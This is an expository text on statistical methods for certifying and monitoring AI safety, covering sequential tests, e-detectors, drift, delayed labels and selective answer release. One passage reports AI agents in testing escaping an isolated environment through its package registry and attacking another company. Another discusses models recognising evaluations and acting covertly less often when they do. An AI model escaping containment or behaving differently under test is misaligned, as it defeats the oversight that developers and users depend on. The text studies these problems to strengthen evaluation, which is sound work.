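| Medium | 50–75% |
| Large | 25–40% |

Each audit ran 100 times, with a limit of 40 steps and 250 questions. An auditor that already knew where the failure was could finish in 15 to 25 questions. An adaptive auditor, which retrained a small neural network after each answer to predict where the system would fail next, needed more questions but detected the failures more often than two auditors with fixed plans. One of these sampled evenly across the known categories, and the other used 30 extra questions to learn where to look and then kept to that plan.

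Both fixed plans often passed faulty systems. These passes were statistically correct because the auditor's null hypothesis is only that this search will find a failure, and the search had not found one. Zhou and colleagues warn that readers may take such a pass as proof that the system is sound. When the system was sound, no auditor reported a failure, and the adaptive auditors took longer to pass it because they were better at finding its weakest areas.

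Few questions were needed because the threshold was generous. An 85% threshold allows the system to be wrong 15% of the time, and the largest planted failure made it wrong 60–75% of the time in chemistry. In the running example, the limit is 1% and the bad setting fails 5% of the time, so even an auditor who knows which setting to test needs about 73 tests.

The other main experiment used a real program that reads hospital notes and extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing or drug use. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The program agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% for flagging high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last drug use. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 83%, and 11 categories fell below it.

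Over 40 repetitions, the adaptive auditor again did better than the fixed plans, and only an auditor told in advance about some weak categories beat it. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories (the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84). This search was easier than many real ones because the text the auditor read for each comparison included the definition of the category. A fault that is not reflected in the wording of the input would be harder to find.

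### What a pass certifies

Passing the audit means rejecting the auditor's null, which supports only the claim that, at some step from m onwards, the auditor picked at least one subgroup that met the threshold. Suppose that a system is 95% accurate in nine subjects and 70% accurate in a tenth, and an auditor with a threshold of 85% divides the tests equally. Overall, 92.5% of the answers are correct. If the auditor bets on that figure, the system typically passes about 114 tests after the budget is spent. Meanwhile, the bet that the system is failing loses money, because nine out of ten tests are in good subjects. This repeats the mistake of certifying the average, whereas Berger's rule would have required the tenth subject to pass separately.

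To claim more, the auditor has to know how often the search misses a real failure. One way to measure this is to plant failures, for example by running red-team campaigns on a model known to be dangerous. If an audit misses 20% of planted failures of a given size, a system with a similar failure passes at most 20% of the time. The measurement covers only failures like the ones somebody thought to plant.

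Zhou and colleagues also suggest matching the budget to the number of cases a typical user would try. Passing the test then means that such a user would not be expected to find a failure, which is a weaker claim than safety everywhere. In their experiment with science questions, budgets of 10, 40 and 70 steps gave similar results.

Auditors who write their own test cases also usually do not know how common those cases are in real use, so a failure they find may affect far fewer than 5% of users. If they find no failures, the result covers only the uses they thought of.

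### Covering settings that nobody listed

Random sampling from actual use can cover unlisted settings without searching for them. If the overall failure rate is below 0.05%, no subgroup that makes up 5% of use can have a failure rate of 1% or more, because its failures alone would bring the overall rate to 0.05%. By the clean-record rule, 5,990 random uses without a failure certify with 95% confidence that the overall rate is below 0.05%, so the limit on subgroup failure rates holds with the same confidence, however the subgroups are defined.

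For subgroups that make up at least a tenth of use, 2,995 clean tests are enough. That is only five more than ten listed settings require, and the result also covers every other group of that size.

This method can fail to certify a safe system no matter how long the tester continues. An assistant that fails 0.2% of the time in every group is well within the 1% limit, but its overall failure rate is above the 0.1% that the method requires. With listed settings, a tester can certify that assistant by running more tests in each one. Random sampling also provides little information about small groups. Even if the overall failure rate is just under 0.1%, the system could fail every time in a setting that accounts for one use in 2,000.

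*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that a growing test set does not remove the problem of untested inputs. Suppose all possible inputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and testers check every input up to t at stage t. One can construct a series of systems in which the system at stage t behaves safely on every input up to t and unsafely on every later one. Each system passes all its tests, so nobody who looks only at the tested inputs can distinguish it from a safe system.

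Gumbau Mezquita notes that such a series is unlikely to arise by accident. The construction also requires a predictable test set. If testers fix the system first and then draw inputs at random from real use, the system cannot match its safe behaviour to the tests, and the clean-record rule still holds. The argument refutes the claim that a finite set of tests can show safety on every input, but it refutes a claim about a failure rate only if the developer has seen the test set and trained the system to pass it.

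Attackers are a more practical concern, because they choose inputs that the tests missed. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) discusses an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated computing environment and about 700 of them attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but the agents combined several previously unknown weaknesses to get out through its package registry, the only component with even limited internet access. A low failure rate under random inputs would have given little protection against agents searching for a way out.

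Kang and Kim argue that passed tests can establish a statement about all inputs only if the list of tests is known to be complete. Complete testing of a real computer is possible in principle but not in practice, because a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states. The alternative is a mathematical proof that no step of the program can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. Engineers have proved such properties for some conventional software, but a proof applies to the system in use only if the mathematical description matches it.

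### Systems that recognise a test

Even a complete list of settings is not enough to certify a system as safe if it behaves differently during tests. Language models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) released a tool that measures how reliably a model can tell the difference and how easily models can recognize a given set of tests as tests.

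Developers usually count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This count misses any recognition the model does not write down. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

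The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments in which researchers added thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removed them. Schoen and colleagues found that this changed how often models took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of models with public weights. Training can also make test results harder to interpret. After OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained models not to act covertly, they acted covertly less often but also became more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

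To see how much this could matter, suppose that an assistant fails 1% of the time in real use, exactly at the limit, but never fails in a test that it recognises. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the testers see a failure rate of (1 − r) × 1%. The next table shows how often it gets through 299 tests without a failure:

| Share of tests recognised | Chance of false certification |
|---|---|
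| 0% | 5% |
| 9% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 100% | 100% |

A tester who knew that the assistant recognised 9% of tests could compensate by running 328 tests instead of 299. In practice the share is unknown. The 9% reported for Claude comes from a different kind of evaluation and includes only cases where the model wrote that it was being tested. If the assistant recognises every test, running more does not help.

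Testers can avoid much of this problem by scoring a random sample of real uses during a limited release. A model may still classify some uses as tests, but it does so equally often in scored and unscored uses. However, real users encounter any failures before testers do.

### Restricting use to the tested settings

A developer can handle unlisted settings by permitting only the listed ones and filtering out all other requests. The certificate then covers only ten settings, which tests can support. Kang and Kim make a similar point about isolated computing environments. If engineers can make a finite list of every way out, they can check each one, and the remaining risk is that the list does not match the real system.

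The filter needs testing as well. Suppose testers examine 2,995 randomly chosen requests that the filter admitted and find that all belong to a listed setting. They can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than one admitted request in 1,000 falls outside the listed settings. Even if the assistant fails on every such request, these failures add less than 0.1 percentage points to its overall failure rate. By Berger's rule, the developer can treat the filter as an eleventh requirement and test it at the full 5% level.

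Restrictions of this sort make the product less useful. Gumbau Mezquita describes them as sacrificing generality for a system that people can check. A bank may accept this for an assistant that only answers questions about accounts, but a company that sells a general assistant would have to refuse much of what its customers want. The figure for the filter also applies only to ordinary users. People who try to disguise a forbidden request do not send a random sample, so the filter needs a separate adversarial test, and the strength of that test again depends on how good the attackers are.

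## To the end of 2026: certificates for systems that change

A bank that restricts its assistant to ten listed settings will eventually want to add an eleventh. The developer will also release new versions, and customers will start asking different questions. A new setting needs only its own test at the usual 5% level, but a new version released after a failure needs a stricter test than the previous version did. A change in what customers ask can make old results misleading even if the assistant stays the same.

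### Adding a setting

Suppose the assistant has passed in ten settings and the bank adds mortgage advice. The developer tests the new setting at the full 5% level, which takes 299 clean tests, and keeps the results from the other ten. Berger's proof covers the longer list without any correction. If any settings on the final list are unsafe, let S be the first unsafe one added. Every certificate issued before S was added is true, and every later one requires S to pass. The chance that the developer ever issues a false certificate is therefore at most 5%, however many settings are added.

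The developer has to commit to a new setting before seeing its results. A developer who tests 20 possible additions and lists only those that pass is naming safe settings, which requires a correction such as Holm's. The assistant also has to stay the same. If the developer adds mortgage rules to the instructions the assistant follows in every setting, that creates a new version, and the old test results no longer apply.

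### Replacing a version after a failure

A version must pass in every setting to get a certificate, but a developer who keeps repairing the assistant needs only one version to pass. Each unsafe version is another chance for a false certificate. Consider five versions in a row that each have a failure rate at the limit in one setting and almost never fail in the others. If the developer tests each version at the 5% level, the chance that at least one gets a certificate is about 23%. With 20 such versions, it is 64%.

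The developer can prevent this by dividing the 5% among the versions. With at most five versions planned, each can have 1%, which takes 459 clean tests per setting. If nobody knows how many versions there will be, the shares have to shrink fast enough that even an endless series adds up to no more than 5%. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, use such a series for tests that a robot restarts at regular intervals. If δ is the total permitted error, the r-th test gets

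δᵣ = δ / (κ (r + 1) ln²(r + 1)),

where κ, about 2.11, is the sum of 1/(n ln² n) over all whole numbers n from 2 upwards. Dividing by κ makes the shares add up to exactly δ. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, instead make the shares proportional to 1/r². The table applies both divisions to successive versions of the assistant, with a total of 5%:

| Version | Share, Trakas and colleagues | Clean tests per setting | Share, inverse square | Clean tests per setting |
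|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 369 | 3.0% | 348 |
| 2 | 0.65% | 501 | 0.76% | 486 |
| 3 | 0.31% | 576 | 0.34% | 567 |
| 5 | 0.123% | 667 | 0.122% | 668 |
| 10 | 0.037% | 785 | 0.030% | 806 |

The inverse-square division needs slightly fewer tests for the first four versions, and the other division needs fewer from the fifth on. With either division, the tenth version needs less than three times the original 299 tests, because the number of tests depends on the logarithm of the share. Each version still has to pass in all ten settings, and each setting can use that version's whole share.

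The developer can then state that, with at least 95% probability, no unsafe version will ever receive a certificate. This requires each version's tests to be valid given all the earlier results. The developer must therefore draw new test prompts for each version after finishing it. A version trained on the prompts that its predecessor failed will probably pass them, whatever its failure rate in real use. Restarting the tests on an unchanged version uses up another share.

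*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) proves a similar lifetime bound for an AI that proposes changes to monitoring rules, such as how soon hospital staff must respond to an alarm. The AI may use past data in any way to choose its proposal, but only results that arrive after the choice count towards approval. The proof allows one attempt for each version of the rules, and each further attempt needs its own share.

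Under a fixed division of the permitted error, a version that passes does not increase the share available to later versions. *Alpha-investing*, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008, treats the permitted error as a fund that successful tests add to. *TACET* (Abuah, 2026) builds this method into a programming language that rejects statistical claims when too little of the fund remains to test them. In one example, each test stakes half the remaining fund. A claim with a p-value of 0.00195 passes at a stake of 0.0125, and the reward raises the next stake to 0.01875, enough for a second claim with a p-value of 0.01367 to pass. If the analyst tests the second claim first, it fails at 0.0125, and only the other claim passes.

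Alpha-investing gives a weaker guarantee than the developer's. It limits the ratio of the expected number of wrong claims to the expected number of accepted claims plus a constant, with the constant included in the denominator. At 5%, a developer who certifies 100 versions could expect about five of those certificates to be false. With a fixed division of 5%, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.05 over the whole series. Alpha-investing may suit a laboratory that compares many experimental versions, but the fixed division is more useful to a bank that relies on each release.

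### When use drifts within a setting

The failure rate in a setting can change while the assistant stays the same, for example because customers begin asking about a new product. Suppose the assistant fails 0.2% of the time in its first 900 uses at the bank and 5% of the time after that. After 1,000 uses, the average is 0.68%, which is within the 1% limit, but the current rate is five times the limit. The average takes 180 uses after the change to reach 1%. A longer safe record would make this delay longer, so if the first period had lasted 9,000 uses, the average would have taken 1,800 uses to reach 1%.

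The evidence behind a certificate has the same weakness. Each bet is fair or unfavourable only if the failure rate at that moment is at or above the limit, so when the evidence reaches 20, the tester can reject the hypothesis that the rate was at or above the limit throughout. The rate may have been below the limit for only part of that time. If the stake never changes, as in Wald's test, the tester can also conclude that the average rate so far was below the limit. A tester who varies the stake cannot conclude this, because the large bets may have fallen in the safe periods, and neither conclusion applies to the next use of the system.

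Trakas and colleagues show this with simulated share prices. They tested whether the chance of a one-day fall of more than 2.3% was below 5%. The test issued a certificate on day 725, when the chance was below 5%, but the chance later rose above 5% again.

Anyone relying on an old certificate needs an upper limit on how much the risk has risen since it was issued. Trakas and colleagues use such a limit for a simulated robot in a maze. The robot's controller predicts how close it will come to each obstacle and adds a safety margin in case the prediction is wrong. It starts with a margin known to be large enough and tests smaller ones as it drives. In one experiment, it starts a new round of tests every 50 steps, and a certificate means that the chance of the prediction error exceeding the margin was below 25% at some earlier moment. The controller may use that margin only while it can show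 that this chance has risen by at most 5 percentage points since then.

With a permitted error of 20%, the guarantee is at least an 80% probability that the risk stays within 30% at every step. It depends on the assumptions that the large margin is always usable and sufficient, and that the engineers know how much the risk can grow when the robot's position, its controls or outside disturbances change.

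Whether the certificates are useful depends on the second assumption. With the tightest bounds on how the risk can grow, the robot's margin averaged 52% of the safe margin, and its mission took 51.3 seconds instead of 54.4. With the loosest bounds, the margin averaged 97% and the robot saved no time. The risk never exceeded 30% in any run with any version of the method, but it did in 65.5% and 99.5% of runs with two methods that control only a long-run average. For a robot, the bounds come from physics and geometry. Nobody has a comparable formula for how much a language model's failure rate can rise when customers change their questions, so its developer has to keep collecting results.

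### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed an alarm for this purpose. Earlier methods often raised an alarm at any change in the data, although many changes do no harm. A clinic may see more cases of flu in winter, for example, without its diagnostic model becoming less accurate. Podkopaev and Ramdas track a chosen measure of error and ignore any increase smaller than a tolerance set in advance. The procedure is:

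1. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's error rate before release.
2. After each new labelled result, update a lower bound on its error rate in use, taken from a confidence sequence.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of error, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. An auditor with a fixed limit, such as 1%, can skip the first step and allow the lower bound the full 5% chance of error. When the error rate may drift, the confidence sequence tracks the average rate since release, using a method that doesn't assume a constant rate.

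That average causes the delay described above. After 9,000 uses at a 0.2% failure rate, the alarm cannot properly sound until there have been at least 1,800 uses at 5%, which produce about 90 failures. An auditor who bets on a 5% failure rate from the start waits even longer, because it takes about 8,300 uses at 5% just to recover what the bets lost in the good period.

One remedy Podkopaev and Ramdas point to is to start a new test at every result and raise an alarm when any test rejects. The test that starts just after the change has no earlier losses to recover. But an unlimited number of tests, each with the same chance of error, will eventually produce a false alarm. The auditor must therefore limit how often false alarms occur, usually by controlling the *average run length*, the average number of results before a false alarm if nothing changes.

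### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) turned this idea into a general method in *E-detectors*. An *e-detector* is a running measure of evidence. Whenever the auditor stops, its expected value is at most the expected number of results so far, whereas the expected value of an e-process is at most 1.

In betting terms, the gambler receives a new dollar before every result and stakes everything on a failure rate of 5%. If M is the money and L is the multiplier, which is 5 for a failure and 0.96 for a clean result, then

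Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) × Lₜ.

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule from classical change detection. The CUSUM rule, also an old one, tops the money up to one dollar whenever it has fallen below that:

Mₜ = max(Mₜ₋₁, 1) × Lₜ.

The auditor raises an alarm when the gambler's money reaches a threshold of b dollars. The gambler pays in one dollar per result, and while the setting is safe, the gambler's expected money is at most the total paid in. The gambler holds at least b dollars at the alarm, so the expected number of results before a false alarm is at least b.

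With b = 10,000, a setting exactly at the limit produces a false alarm at most once in 10,000 uses on average. If the failure rate rises to 5%, the money reaches the threshold after roughly 220 uses, or 11 failures, no matter how long the good period lasted. Smaller changes take longer to detect, and an auditor who correctly bets on a rise to 2% waits about 2,350 uses. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) builds a detector from confidence sequences instead of bets and also finds that the average delay is shorter for more harmful changes.

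The method doesn't require a full model of the data. Shin and colleagues applied it to the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that had played badly in 2010–11. They looked for a rise in the team's average points difference from −1 or lower to above 1, and assumed only that no game would be won or lost by more than 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the detector raised an alarm in 2014–15, after LeBron James had returned.

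### Limiting false alarms over many settings

An auditor watching ten settings also wants to know which of them has changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that a finite average run length conflicts with the usual error rates. If no setting ever changes, a detector with a finite average run length will still eventually raise an alarm, and an auditor who acts on the first alarm will certainly be wrong, however long it took to arrive.

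One proposal is to divide the error by the expected length of monitoring, a measure called *error over patience*. Suppose the auditor will watch ten settings for at most 10,000 rounds and accepts a 5% chance of naming a setting that has not changed. Dividing 5% by 10,000 rounds and then by ten settings gives 1/2,000,000, so the threshold for each setting's e-detector is 2,000,000. A second procedure lowers this to 2,000,000/r when r settings reach the lower value together, but it controls the expected share of named settings that have not changed, rather than the chance of naming any such setting. In simulations with 100 streams, this second procedure found more true changes and found them sooner than an older method adjusted to give the same guarantee.

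The alternative is to limit false alarms over all time by using e-processes. The gambler gets a single dollar for each setting and, as in Zhou and colleagues' audits, spreads it over bets that begin at different rounds, for instance with 1/(j(j + 1)) of a dollar for round j. The threshold is then only 200, and if no setting changes, the chance that the auditor ever raises an alarm is at most 5%. But the bet on a late change starts with very little money. This table shows roughly how many rounds it takes to name a setting whose failure rate rises from within the limit to 5%:

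| Round at which the change begins | E-detector, at most 10,000 rounds | E-process, no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 351 | 242 |
| 100 | 351 | 352 |
| 1,000 | 351 | 463 |

The e-process would take about 574 rounds to detect a change at round 10,000. If an alarm only prompts someone to read a few transcripts, an occasional false alarm does little harm, and the auditor can use an e-detector with a much lower threshold. The guarantee over all time may be worth a longer wait when an alarm takes the assistant out of service in every bank.

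### Late and missing labels

These waits apply only if somebody checks each use immediately. In fraud detection, a bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only weeks later, when the customer reports it. Suppose an assistant handles 500 requests a day, the bank learns after 30 days whether each one went wrong, and the failure rate rises to 5%. About 750 failures will occur before the first label from after the change arrives. The e-detector then needs less than half a day's labels to raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee also holds when labels arrive late and in batches, but any alarm based on labels must still wait for them.

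Late labels can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose nurses must respond to an alarm within ten minutes. A response after one minute can be recorded as a success immediately, but a failure is known only after ten minutes. A tester who records each result as soon as it is known will count the recent successes and leave out the recent failures. Lanotte avoids this by recording every result only after its full time window has passed. If the rules change in the meantime, the result still counts under the version in force when the alarm sounded.

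Many companies watch *proxies* while they wait, such as shifts in the inputs or in the model's scores. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested proxies on about 590,000 card transactions, adding artificial changes and hiding the labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of proxies detected every change that affected the inputs but missed the one that changed the right answers while the inputs looked the same. This is one author's preprint on one data set, but the second result also follows from logic. If a bank raises its fees and the assistant keeps quoting the old ones, customers ask the same questions and get the same answers, so no proxy calculated from those questions and answers will change.

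One common proxy estimates a model's accuracy from its stated confidence. This works only while the confidence matches how often the model is right. Solozobov notes that when the right answers change, the two no longer match and the estimate is usually too high.

A small random sample of labels can correct a proxy. Suppose an automatic judge flags 0.6% of 10,000 responses, and experts check a random 500 of those responses and find two failures that the judge missed and no false flags. Those two are 0.4% of the sample, so the corrected estimate is 0.6% + 0.4% = 1.0%. The uncertainty comes mainly from the cases where the judge and the experts disagree, which are rare if the judge is good. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this type of estimate to models in use.

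### Releasing only some of the answers

Khosravi and Huo consider a hospital whose assistant keeps learning from new cases. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of the released answers to fail an automatic check, for example on drug doses. Their method, Conformal Selective Acting, lets the assistant withhold answers. The method samples five answers to each question and uses their agreement as a measure of confidence. It then runs an e-process for each of 15 confidence thresholds, counting only the answers that the threshold would release. The assistant uses the most permissive threshold that has passed, and releases nothing if none has.

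The proof requires that each update use only past results, that the failure rate rise as the threshold becomes more permissive, and that drift between restarts of the tests stay within a known bound. Under these conditions, the share of failures among released answers is, with high probability, at most the limit plus an allowance for drift plus a term that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers released. Because that term is larger when few answers have been released, the contract's 5% is not guaranteed early on.

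Khosravi and Huo ran three sets of experiments, counting a violation if the share of failures broke the limit:

| Experiment | Streams | Violations | Answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight stored sets of questions | 480 | 0 | 53% on average at the main limits |
| Five models that learned during the test | 100 | 0 | at least 50% in every case |
| Sixteen deliberately difficult orderings | 160 | 0 | none at all in nine of the 16 |

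On medical exam questions, the model failed 31.5% of the time. With a failure limit of 20%, the method released 39.4% of the model's answers, and 11.4% of those failed. Five simpler methods, some of which adjust as results arrive and some of which don't, exceeded the failure limit in every run at the main limits.

The last row contradicts the paper's claim that the method is the only one of ten to stay within the limit and keep releasing answers in every case. It never broke the limit, but in more than half of the difficult orderings it did so by releasing no answers. The 100 streams in the second row are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Khosravi and Huo made them by reshuffling results from five live runs. The limits ranged from 5% to 40%, far above the 1% in the running example, and the experiments always counted the automatic check as correct.

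Even where the method works, it limits only the average over all released answers, so a hospital could meet its contract while most answers about newborns fail. Lanotte proves that this problem can arise when a system changes. In his example, the success rate for a protected group falls from 99% to zero while the overall rate stays the same, so the system still passes a test of the overall rate. His remedy is a smaller version of Berger's. He adds a separate test for the protected group and requires the system to pass both.

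That test can take a long time. Lanotte's method needs 928 results without a failure to show a success rate of at least 90% in the group, with a permitted error of 1.25%. If the group makes up 1% of cases, collecting those results takes 92,800 cases on average. Most of them are needed because the formula is cautious. With the same limit and error, a test that passes only if there are no failures needs 42 results, or about 4,200 cases.
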